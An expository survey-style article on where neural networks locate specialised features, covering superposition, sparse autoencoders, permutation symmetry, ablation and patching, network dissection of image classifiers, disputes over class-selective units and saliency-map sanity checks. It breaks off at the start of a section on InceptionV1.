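# Where neural networks keep specialised features, and whether their layout is ordered

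## What it means for a feature to have a location, and how one is found

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good. The trained network has no labels showing what its parts do. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such systems, have looked for specialised parts since the 1980s. They have found many, including some that respond to curves, some that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words, and some that respond to one person's name.

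We can ask whether a specialised feature has a location in a neural network, so that somebody could point to it, measure it or remove it, and whether these locations are ordered, as areas of the brain are. Both questions require a definition of "location", because a network has no physical extent. It consists of lists of numbers, and the first number in a list is no closer to the second than to the thousandth.

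### Candidate locations

The smallest place a feature might be located is a unit, which is one number that the network computes on the way to its output. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies each small set of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a grid of values called a channel, and in these networks a whole channel counts as one unit. Some image networks also split a layer into parallel branches with separate weights, and a branch is then a larger place to look for features.

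Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the incoming vector once the attention output has joined it. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) The attention part consists of several heads working side by side, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, handles one token position at a time. It expands the vector into a much longer list of hidden numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list back to the original length. Those hidden numbers are what most writers on language models mean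 by "neurons". Because every layer adds to the stream, its final value is the starting vector plus a sum of contributions, one from each head and each MLP, and a researcher can single out any term of that sum.

A location can also be a combination of units. A layer's possible outputs form its activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, may lie along an axis, so that a single unit carries it, or along a direction that combines hundreds of units. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features are directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

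An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so one could rotate its whole coordinate system, adjust the weights that read and write it to match, and get the same behaviour. A claim that a feature is located in coordinate 412 of the residual stream therefore needs more support than the same claim about neuron 412 of an MLP.

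### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network stores more features than the layer has units by giving them these overlapping directions.

Two units are enough to show how this can work. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. When only the first feature is present, the layer's output is (1, 0). To read a feature, we multiply each unit's output by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. The readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features occur together, their readings are 0.5 each, half of what they should be. The scheme works well as long as features are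 sparse, meaning few are present at once. It also makes single units hard to interpret. All three features affect the first unit, so setting it to zero erases the first feature and weakens the other two.

Units that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic, and the usual remedy has been the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes a long list z of feature strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

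z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b), ĥ = W_dec·z

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most of the z values to zero. λ sets the trade-off between them, and m is usually several times d. The columns of W_dec must keep length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every z and doubling every column, without making the code any sparser.

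The penalty also makes the SAE understate a feature's strength. If a single feature of true strength a is present, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. Other faults affect location more directly. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for that word includes part of the "starts with S" direction. They also report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A direction that appears in one SAE but not another is a weak candidate for a feature's location in the network.

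How much superposition trained networks contain is unsettled. Polysemantic units were the main evidence for it, but they can also arise without it. An Alignment Forum note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three ways this can happen: features at right angles to each other that do not line up with the units, features that are not linear, and representations that combine parts without having separate features. For example, features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so two units can represent them without superposition, yet both units respond to both features.

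In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples, one of which he had helped to find. They came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture and to weak tools. He reports that with an improved architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job, often with small related ones. He acknowledges that this estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

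Measurements from several groups support treating individual MLP neurons as features. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look polysemantic. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

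Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs and sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both results can be true because a small share of a very large model is still many neurons, so sparsity in this sense does not make an explanation short.

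Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, predicts something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but none among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a single neuron is a reasonable place to look for a feature inside an MLP, while a direction is the better guess in the residual stream.

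### Where the expectation of a map came from

The idea that specialised parts ought to lie in some order comes from neuroscience. In mammals, neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points on the visual cortex, which therefore holds a distorted copy of the visual field, called a retinotopic map. From the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and later of monkeys, and found cells that respond to edges at a particular angle. As the electrode moved sideways through the tissue, the preferred angle mostly changed in small steps, which is the basis of the orientation map. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used brain imaging to identify the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more to faces than to other objects. They used what researchers now call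 a functional localiser, which involves showing two sets of stimuli, marking the places that respond more to one set, and then testing those places on fresh stimuli.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compared the methods of neuroscience and interpretability and found close counterparts for localisation, the selectivity of single cells and causal manipulation. They also caution that biologists' complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* did not, on its own, explain how the worm behaves.

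The analogy between cortex and neural networks weakens on physical layout, which matters most for maps. In cortex, long connections take up space and energy, and adjacent cells tend to share inputs. The units in an ordinary network layer aren't adjacent to one another, and their connections have no physical length that would take up space or energy.

### What survives renumbering

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

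y = 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x)

For x = 1 the hidden units have the values 2 and 0, and y is 6. For x = −2 they have the values 0 and 2, and y is 10. Now swap the two units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it:

y = 5·ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(2x)

For x = 1 the hidden values are now 0 and 2, and y is still 6. For x = −2 they are 2 and 0, and y is still 10. y stays the same for every x because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so the numbering of the units is arbitrary.

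This property, permutation symmetry, holds for ordinary layers of any width. If P is a matrix that shuffles the hidden units and σ is a function that acts on each unit alone, then

W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ)·σ(PW₁h + Pb₁)

Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its connections. So if the neurons for some subject had neighbouring numbers, that closeness would mean nothing in itself. The same is true of the channels of an ordinary convolutional layer, the heads of a standard attention layer and the entries in an SAE's dictionary. The positions within a channel's grid are an exception because they correspond to positions in the image, but that layout is part of the network's design and is not learned. Branches also limit reordering, because a unit cannot simply swap places with one in another branch that has different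 wiring.

The order of layers matters. Layer 5 takes layer 4's output as its input, so swapping the two would usually change the function the network computes. A claim about this order might be that simple properties become readable at earlier layers than complex ones.

A designer can also give the units positions, for instance by assigning each a point on a flat sheet and adding a term to the training loss that is lower when neighbouring units respond similarly. Swapping two distant units then increases the loss, which gives "next to" a meaning. These networks are called topographic, and researchers search them for counterparts of the brain's maps, including face-selective patches.

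The remaining kind of order is in the geometry of activation space. Renumbering the units reorders the coordinates of every activation vector in the same way, so distances and angles stay the same. For example, the dot product of (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 3) is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and reversing the coordinates of both vectors gives 0 + 2 + 2, which is also 4. One can therefore meaningfully ask whether related features have nearby directions, or whether successive values of a quantity lie along a line or a curve. However, one can also rescale a ReLU unit without changing the network's output, since 3·ReLU(2x) equals 6·ReLU(x), and rescaling does change angles. Geometric findings therefore depend on the scale each unit had after training, or on how the researcher normalised the activations.

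### Methods, and what each can establish

Activation mapping records which inputs, or which parts of an image, make a unit or a layer respond. A researcher might run a million sentences through a model and read the twenty that activate a neuron most, or compare the neuron's average response to two sets of inputs. This measures the unit's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one kind of input than to others.

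In probing, researchers collect a layer's activations for inputs with known labels and train a small classifier or regression, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures decodability, which is how well a probe can predict the property from that layer's activations, whether or not the network uses the property there. A powerful probe may compute the property from other information in the activations, so researchers prefer linear probes and compare them with controls.

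Ablation means removing a part's contribution and measuring how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, which is simple but can put the network into a state that no real input produces. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. Resampled ablation replaces it with its value on another input, which is at least a value the part really takes. A direction can also be ablated by subtracting from an activation its component along that direction.

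Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The two inputs usually differ in a single respect, such as the name of a city, and researchers test whether the output changes to match the run the activation came from. The procedure is close to resampled ablation, except that the source run is chosen to transfer a known piece of information rather than to destroy information.

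Interventions of this kind bear on three further standards of evidence. Necessity asks whether removing a part destroys an ability, sufficiency whether the part alone restores it, and specificity whether other abilities are spared. Barez and colleagues turn them into scores. With M as the network's performance on a task,

necessity = 1 − M(part ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(intact)

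specificity = effect on the target task / sum of effects on the target and control tasks

where an effect is the size of the change in M that ablating the part causes. Suppose that ablation cuts accuracy on a five-way multiple-choice test from 80% to 20%. Necessity is 0.75, although guessing alone would give 20% and the ability has in fact gone completely. If accuracy on each of two control tasks falls by 10 points, specificity is 60 / (60 + 10 + 10), again 0.75. With no control tasks it would be 1 whatever the part did, so the score is only as good as the choice of controls. Barez and colleagues also note that the groups of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

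For patching, the usual score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the copied activation closes. If the right answer has probability 0.1 in the receiving run, 0.9 in the donor run and 0.5 after the patch, the score is one half. This score measures a weaker kind of sufficiency than the formula above requires, because the rest of the receiving network still contributes to the output.

These standards can give different results. In an invented example, a network that grades film reviews has a hidden layer with two units: s, which is 1 for a favourable review and 0 otherwise, and c, which is 1 if the review is in capital letters and 0 otherwise. The grade is y = 4s + 0·c. Activation mapping shows that c is perfectly selective for capitals, and a probe detects capitals from the layer with 100% accuracy. But setting c to zero changes no grade, and neither does patching it from one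 review into another. Capitalisation is decodable and easy to locate, but Barez and colleagues would not call it a feature, because their definition also requires an effect on behaviour.

A small change to the example produces the opposite mistake. Suppose the network holds two copies of the verdict, s₁ and s₂, and the grade is 4 times the larger of them. Ablating either copy alone doesn't change the grade, even though the network uses both. The grade changes only when both are ablated together.

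| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation mapping | Selectivity | Whether the response affects the output |
| Probing | Decodability | Whether later layers use the property |
| Ablation | Necessity; sufficiency, if everything else is ablated; specificity, if there are control tasks | Whether a part that seems unnecessary has a duplicate |
| Activation patching | Sufficiency, in the weaker sense; necessity, if the donor run lacks the property; specificity, if there are control tasks | Whether the result holds for other layers, tokens and pairs of inputs |

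All four methods can also produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon into a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found "active" spots because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. Searches through networks run the same risk. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a test that passes one neuron in a thousand by chance would pass about 459 of them. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against an alternative hypothesis. The easiest comparison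 is with an untrained copy of the same network.

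## Object detectors in image classifiers

Network dissection is a standard way to look for single-unit features in an image network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017) and applied it to convolutional classifiers, where a unit is a channel. They tested whether each unit responds in the parts of a picture that a person would label as a lamp, a wheel or grass.

### Scoring a unit

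The method needs images already labelled to show what appears where. Bau and colleagues merged five collections into the Broden data set, which covers 1,197 concepts across colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Scoring a unit then takes four steps.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, the grid of values that shows how strongly it responds at each position.
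2. Find the unit's threshold, the value it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, filling the gaps between grid points by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked region M with the labelled region L.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

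Suppose the unit's response covers 400 pixels, a dog covers 300, and the two regions share 100. The union is 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the score is 100/600, or about 0.17. The actual score is the total number of shared pixels across the whole data set divided by the total number of pixels in the unions. A unit counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04 for at least one concept, and it is labelled with its highest-scoring concept.

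The cut-off of 0.04 looks very low. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that nobody justified it, and that even the best units shown reach only about 0.3. Scores are low partly because a unit that marks far fewer pixels than the concept covers cannot score high. Suppose trees cover 5% of all pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of pixels, all of them on trees, scores 0.5/5 = 0.1, the maximum for a unit that marks so few. A unit that marks 0.5% of pixels at random scores about 0.005. For a concept of this size, 0.04 is therefore roughly nine times the chance level and 40% of the maximum. The more serious worry is that each unit gets 1,197 chances to pass. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

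### What the units match, and at what depth

Three years later the group applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) marked the top 1% of each unit's responses and replaced human labels with those of a separate image-labelling network, but kept the cut-off at 0.04. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts had more than one unit.

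One of those units responds to aeroplanes, although none of the 365 scene labels is "aeroplane". Its IoU is just 0.09, which means it traces their outlines badly. Yet a simple threshold on its strongest response separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The mix of concepts that units detect changes with depth. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, and asked them to describe the unit. Other people then checked the descriptions. The table shows how many units had confirmed descriptions, by type of concept.

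| Layer | Units | Describable | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In the first layer, 63% of the describable units detect colours, while in the fifth, 59% detect objects. Raters accepted network dissection's automatic labels for 71% of the describable units in layer 5 but only 37% in layer 1, partly because Broden has no suitable labels for what early units detect, such as curves.

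This order runs across layers, so renumbering the units within a layer doesn't change it, but it depends on the network's task. An image generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning random numbers into a picture. In a 15-layer generator of kitchen scenes, Bau and colleagues found the most object and part classes in the middle of the network, at the fifth layer, which had 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. Order within a layer, such as clusters of face units, is studied in topographic networks.

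### The rotation test

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of high-level units seemed as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Perhaps every direction in activation space looks meaningful to someone who searches through enough concepts. If so, calling one unit the location of "lamp" would be arbitrary.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. They multiplied the layer's output f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each of the 256 new numbers was a mixture of all the old ones. This destroys no information, because multiplying the rotated output Qf(x) by Qᵀ recovers f(x), and the rest of the network then gives the same answers as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it less.

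Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and networks trained on objects, and interpretability dropped in both. To check that the rotated layer was still usable for learning, they retrained the upper layers on it and got 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with the original axes.

The test controls for the low threshold. With the same threshold and the same 1,197 attempts, random directions match about a fifth as many concepts as the units do, so chance matches from the search can't account for most of the original results. The test also shows that, in these networks, the unit axes are better places to look for concepts than random directions. It doesn't show that they are the best places, since a well-chosen combination of units might detect lamps better than any single unit does.

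Some evidence does not rely on human labels. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), Khosla and colleagues found that the axes of vision and hearing networks match one another, and match recordings from sensory cortex, more closely than randomly rotated axes do. The directions represented by individual units are therefore partly the same in systems that have never shared weights. In language models, the same test gave an intermediate result. The axes carry information that a rotation would lose, but some rotated axes align better than the original ones.

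### Why features line up with units

The most common explanation is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. In a layer with two units and two features of strength 0 or 1, ReLU leaves the features unchanged if they lie along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The features could instead lie along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are also at right angles. When only the second feature is present, the layer then holds (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU changes to (0.71, 0). Both features now read as 0.5, although the first was absent and the second had strength 1.

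This encourages features to align with the axes during training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that some operation in the network singles out in this way, and stresses that features often fail to align with it despite the incentive. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the idea with new activation functions that single out directions other than the unit axes, and activations clustered around those directions instead. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), points out that the earlier experiment did not include functions that treat all directions alike, so it could not show whether clustering itself needs a function with preferred directions.

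The activation function cannot fully explain specialised units, because they also appear in layers without one. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, studied several vision networks, including transformers whose layer outputs pass through no activation function. They used a network's units to predict brain-scan responses from one person viewing photographs, kept only the units with the largest weights in that prediction, and fitted it again. If a few units carry most of the predictive information, the prediction should lose less accuracy with the original axes than with rotated ones. This was true for some transformers, and the original axes did as well as axes chosen to capture as much variance as possible.

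Transformers of the same design concentrated the brain-predicting signal in fewer units when they were trained to match pictures with captions, or trained without labels, than when they were trained on ImageNet's categories. Robinson and Bonner suggest the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, as a possible cause. Common optimisers keep a separate running record for each weight, which gives the unit axes a special status even if the network's formula does not. Their study compared trained models and did not vary the optimiser, so this remains a hypothesis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead derives privileged axes from the constraints of the task.

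Older dissection results also point to training conditions. Zhou and colleagues found that:

- different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors;
- networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on single objects, plausibly because scenes contain many objects;
- a network that learned to colourise black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, having never received colour as input;
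- batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, cut the number of detectors substantially while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

They guess that batch normalisation, by evening out the scales, lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 showed that design matters too. The number of features that have their own unit therefore depends partly on how the network was built and trained.

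### Removing the units

Bau and colleagues tested whether VGG-16 uses its detectors by setting units in its last convolutional layer to zero and measuring how well the network could still distinguish one kind of scene from all others. Guessing scores 50% on this test.

The four units whose individual removal most damaged the classifier's recognition of ski resorts were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing units in groups.

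| Units removed (of 512) | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

This ability depends almost entirely on twenty units. Removing them eliminates 89% of the accuracy above chance, and keeping only them, with the earlier layers intact, preserves 88% of it. Results were similar across scenes. Removing a class's own top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

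The damage is specific, though less so than the overall figure suggests. Each scene makes up 1/365 of the test, so a complete failure on ski resorts could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too. Bau and colleagues also chose the 20 units by how much damage their removal caused on training images, not by how well they matched a concept. The experiment therefore shows that a few units support each class. The separate finding that those units detect nameable objects is based on the observation that units important to many classes tend to have higher IoU scores.

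Their test on an image generator avoids this gap because they picked units by IoU alone. In a network that draws churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Other objects stayed as they were, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added a door where a building could have one, in a size and style that suited the building. It almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. These units therefore cause trees and doors to appear, but nearly half the tree area remained after the removal, and later layers can suppress a door.

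### The dispute over selective units

In 2018 a group at DeepMind questioned whether selective units deserve the attention they get. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave every unit a class selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for "cat" and 1 elsewhere scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. They then removed units one at a time to see whether losing the more selective ones did more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended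 to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the effect of removing a unit. They reproduced the main finding, since removing any single unit from the AlexNet layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But removing a unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half the units in the fifth layer caused a loss above 10 points for some class when removed, and a unit's selectivity predicted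 the largest loss its removal caused in any class.

"Worst loss" should be interpreted with caution because the largest of 365 differences, one per class, will usually be above zero by chance alone. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units did. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's responses, which class its removal would hurt most. On networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right for about 38% of units, a high rate for a choice among 365 classes.

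Ablation has a blind spot that both sides share. It can reveal what a finished network relies on, but not whether the network had to develop that way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty that lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a CIFAR-10 network, a penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, with a loss of about 2 percentage points in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity harmed every network tested.

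Leavitt and Morcos tested whether class information in the penalised networks had moved from single units to combinations of units, which the penalty did not cover. The most selective combinations they found had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity hardly changed. They had not applied the penalty to the output layer, which must be selective for classes to classify images.

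The two groups' results are compatible, because a trained network may depend on its bed unit even if a different network without one may do the same task equally well. Differences between layers explain some of the remaining disagreement. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed a 50-layer ImageNet network through training. Selectivity rose in all layers during the first few passes over the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group. In that last group, removing selective units did more damage throughout training than removing random ones, but in the earlier groups it did less. Penalising selectivity from the start hurt the final network, whereas a penalty that began after five passes made little difference. The class-selective units in early layers therefore seem to be left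 over from a stage of training when they were useful.

The studies also measured different things. A unit can detect an object, such as a bed, without being selective for any one scene class. Morcos and colleagues noted that their result might not apply to feature detectors, because they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features.

Freiesleben accepts that a unit represents a concept only if the unit responds to the concept and removing the unit takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that the dissection work does not adequately show either. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts are matched to any unit. As many as 37 units share the label "airplane". He puts the average loss for a class after removing a single unit at about 8%, and expects that removing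 all 37 airplane units would have little effect.

That last expectation is untested, and the group removals in VGG-16 make it doubtful, because removing 20 units caused near-total failure even though removing one caused only a modest loss. His other points stand. When 37 units match a concept, no single unit is its location, and a concept without a matching unit may still be represented by a combination of units, which network dissection does not search for. The evidence supports the narrower claim that late layers of image classifiers contain small groups of units that particular classes depend on, and that many of these units respond to objects people can name.

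### Where in the image, as opposed to where in the network

Class activation mapping has a similar name to activation mapping but answers a different question. It shows which parts of a picture count as evidence for a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks that end in a particular way: they sum or average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the results. If f_k(x, y) is the activation of unit k at position (x, y), and w_{k,c} is that unit's weight for class c, the score is

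S_c = Σ_k w_{k,c} · Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y)

Swapping the order of the two sums splits the score into one contribution per position, and those contributions form the map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_{k,c} · f_k(x, y), with S_c = Σ_{x,y} M_c(x, y)

Suppose a wheel unit has weight 2 for "car" and a grass unit has weight −1. At a position where their activations are 3 and 1, the "car" map's value is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Zhou and colleagues enlarged such maps to the size of the picture and used them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained without any boxes. With five guesses per image, the network failed on 37.1% of test images, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes.

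Most networks do not end in this way, and rebuilding them costs some accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the fixed weights with gradients, which measure how much the class score y_c would change if an activation changed slightly. With A_k as the activation map of unit k and Z as the number of positions,

α_{k,c} = (1/Z) · Σ_{i,j} ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_{k,c} · A_k)

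The ReLU keeps only evidence for the class. The new method gives the same weights as the older one on networks with the special ending, and it works on other convolutional networks without retraining.

Neither map can locate a feature in the network, because both add up all the units. If one rotates the units with Q, as in the rotation test, and adjusts the weights to match, then (Qw)·(Qf) = w·f at every position. The class activation map therefore stays the same, even though 80% of the distinct concepts lose their detectors. A network with one dog unit and a network that spreads "dog" over 200 units can produce identical maps.

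Such maps can also mislead about the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through each ReLU. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and neither did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. Both resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. Maps from two other methods, which multiply gradients by the input, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signs of their values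 no longer matched the original map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends on the images used. In images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. When a photograph shows a single bird on a plain background, a map of its edges looks much like a map of the evidence for "bird", whatever the network has learned.

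## Curve detectors and the branches of image networks

Network dissection examines units one at a time, so it cannot show whether units with related functions are grouped together. In a plain layer, a unit's position has no meaning because the numbering is arbitrary. Some image networks split their layers into branches. A branch is a sequence of layers that receives no input from the layers parallel to it until the network combines their outputs. Units cannot be swapped freely between branches, so researchers can count the units of each kind in a branch to see whether related ones are concentrated there.

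### AlexNet's two halves

AlexNet is the best-known case of branching. It was too large for one graphics processor (GPU) of its day, which had 3 GB of memory, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, put half of each convolutional layer's filters on each of two GPUs. (A filter is the small set of weights that produces one channel.) To limit the traffic between the GPUs, they connected the third layer's filters to the outputs on both GPUs, but connected those in the second, fourth and fifth layers only to the outputs on their own GPU.

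The first layer has 96 filters, 48 on each GPU, and both GPUs receive the same image. After training, the filters on one GPU largely ignored colour and responded to edges and stripes at particular angles, while those on the other were largely specific to colours. This split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights. Which GPU specialised in colour could vary between runs, since the two halves have the same wiring and filter sizes and nothing in the design favours either one for colour.

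### Curves and colours in InceptionV1

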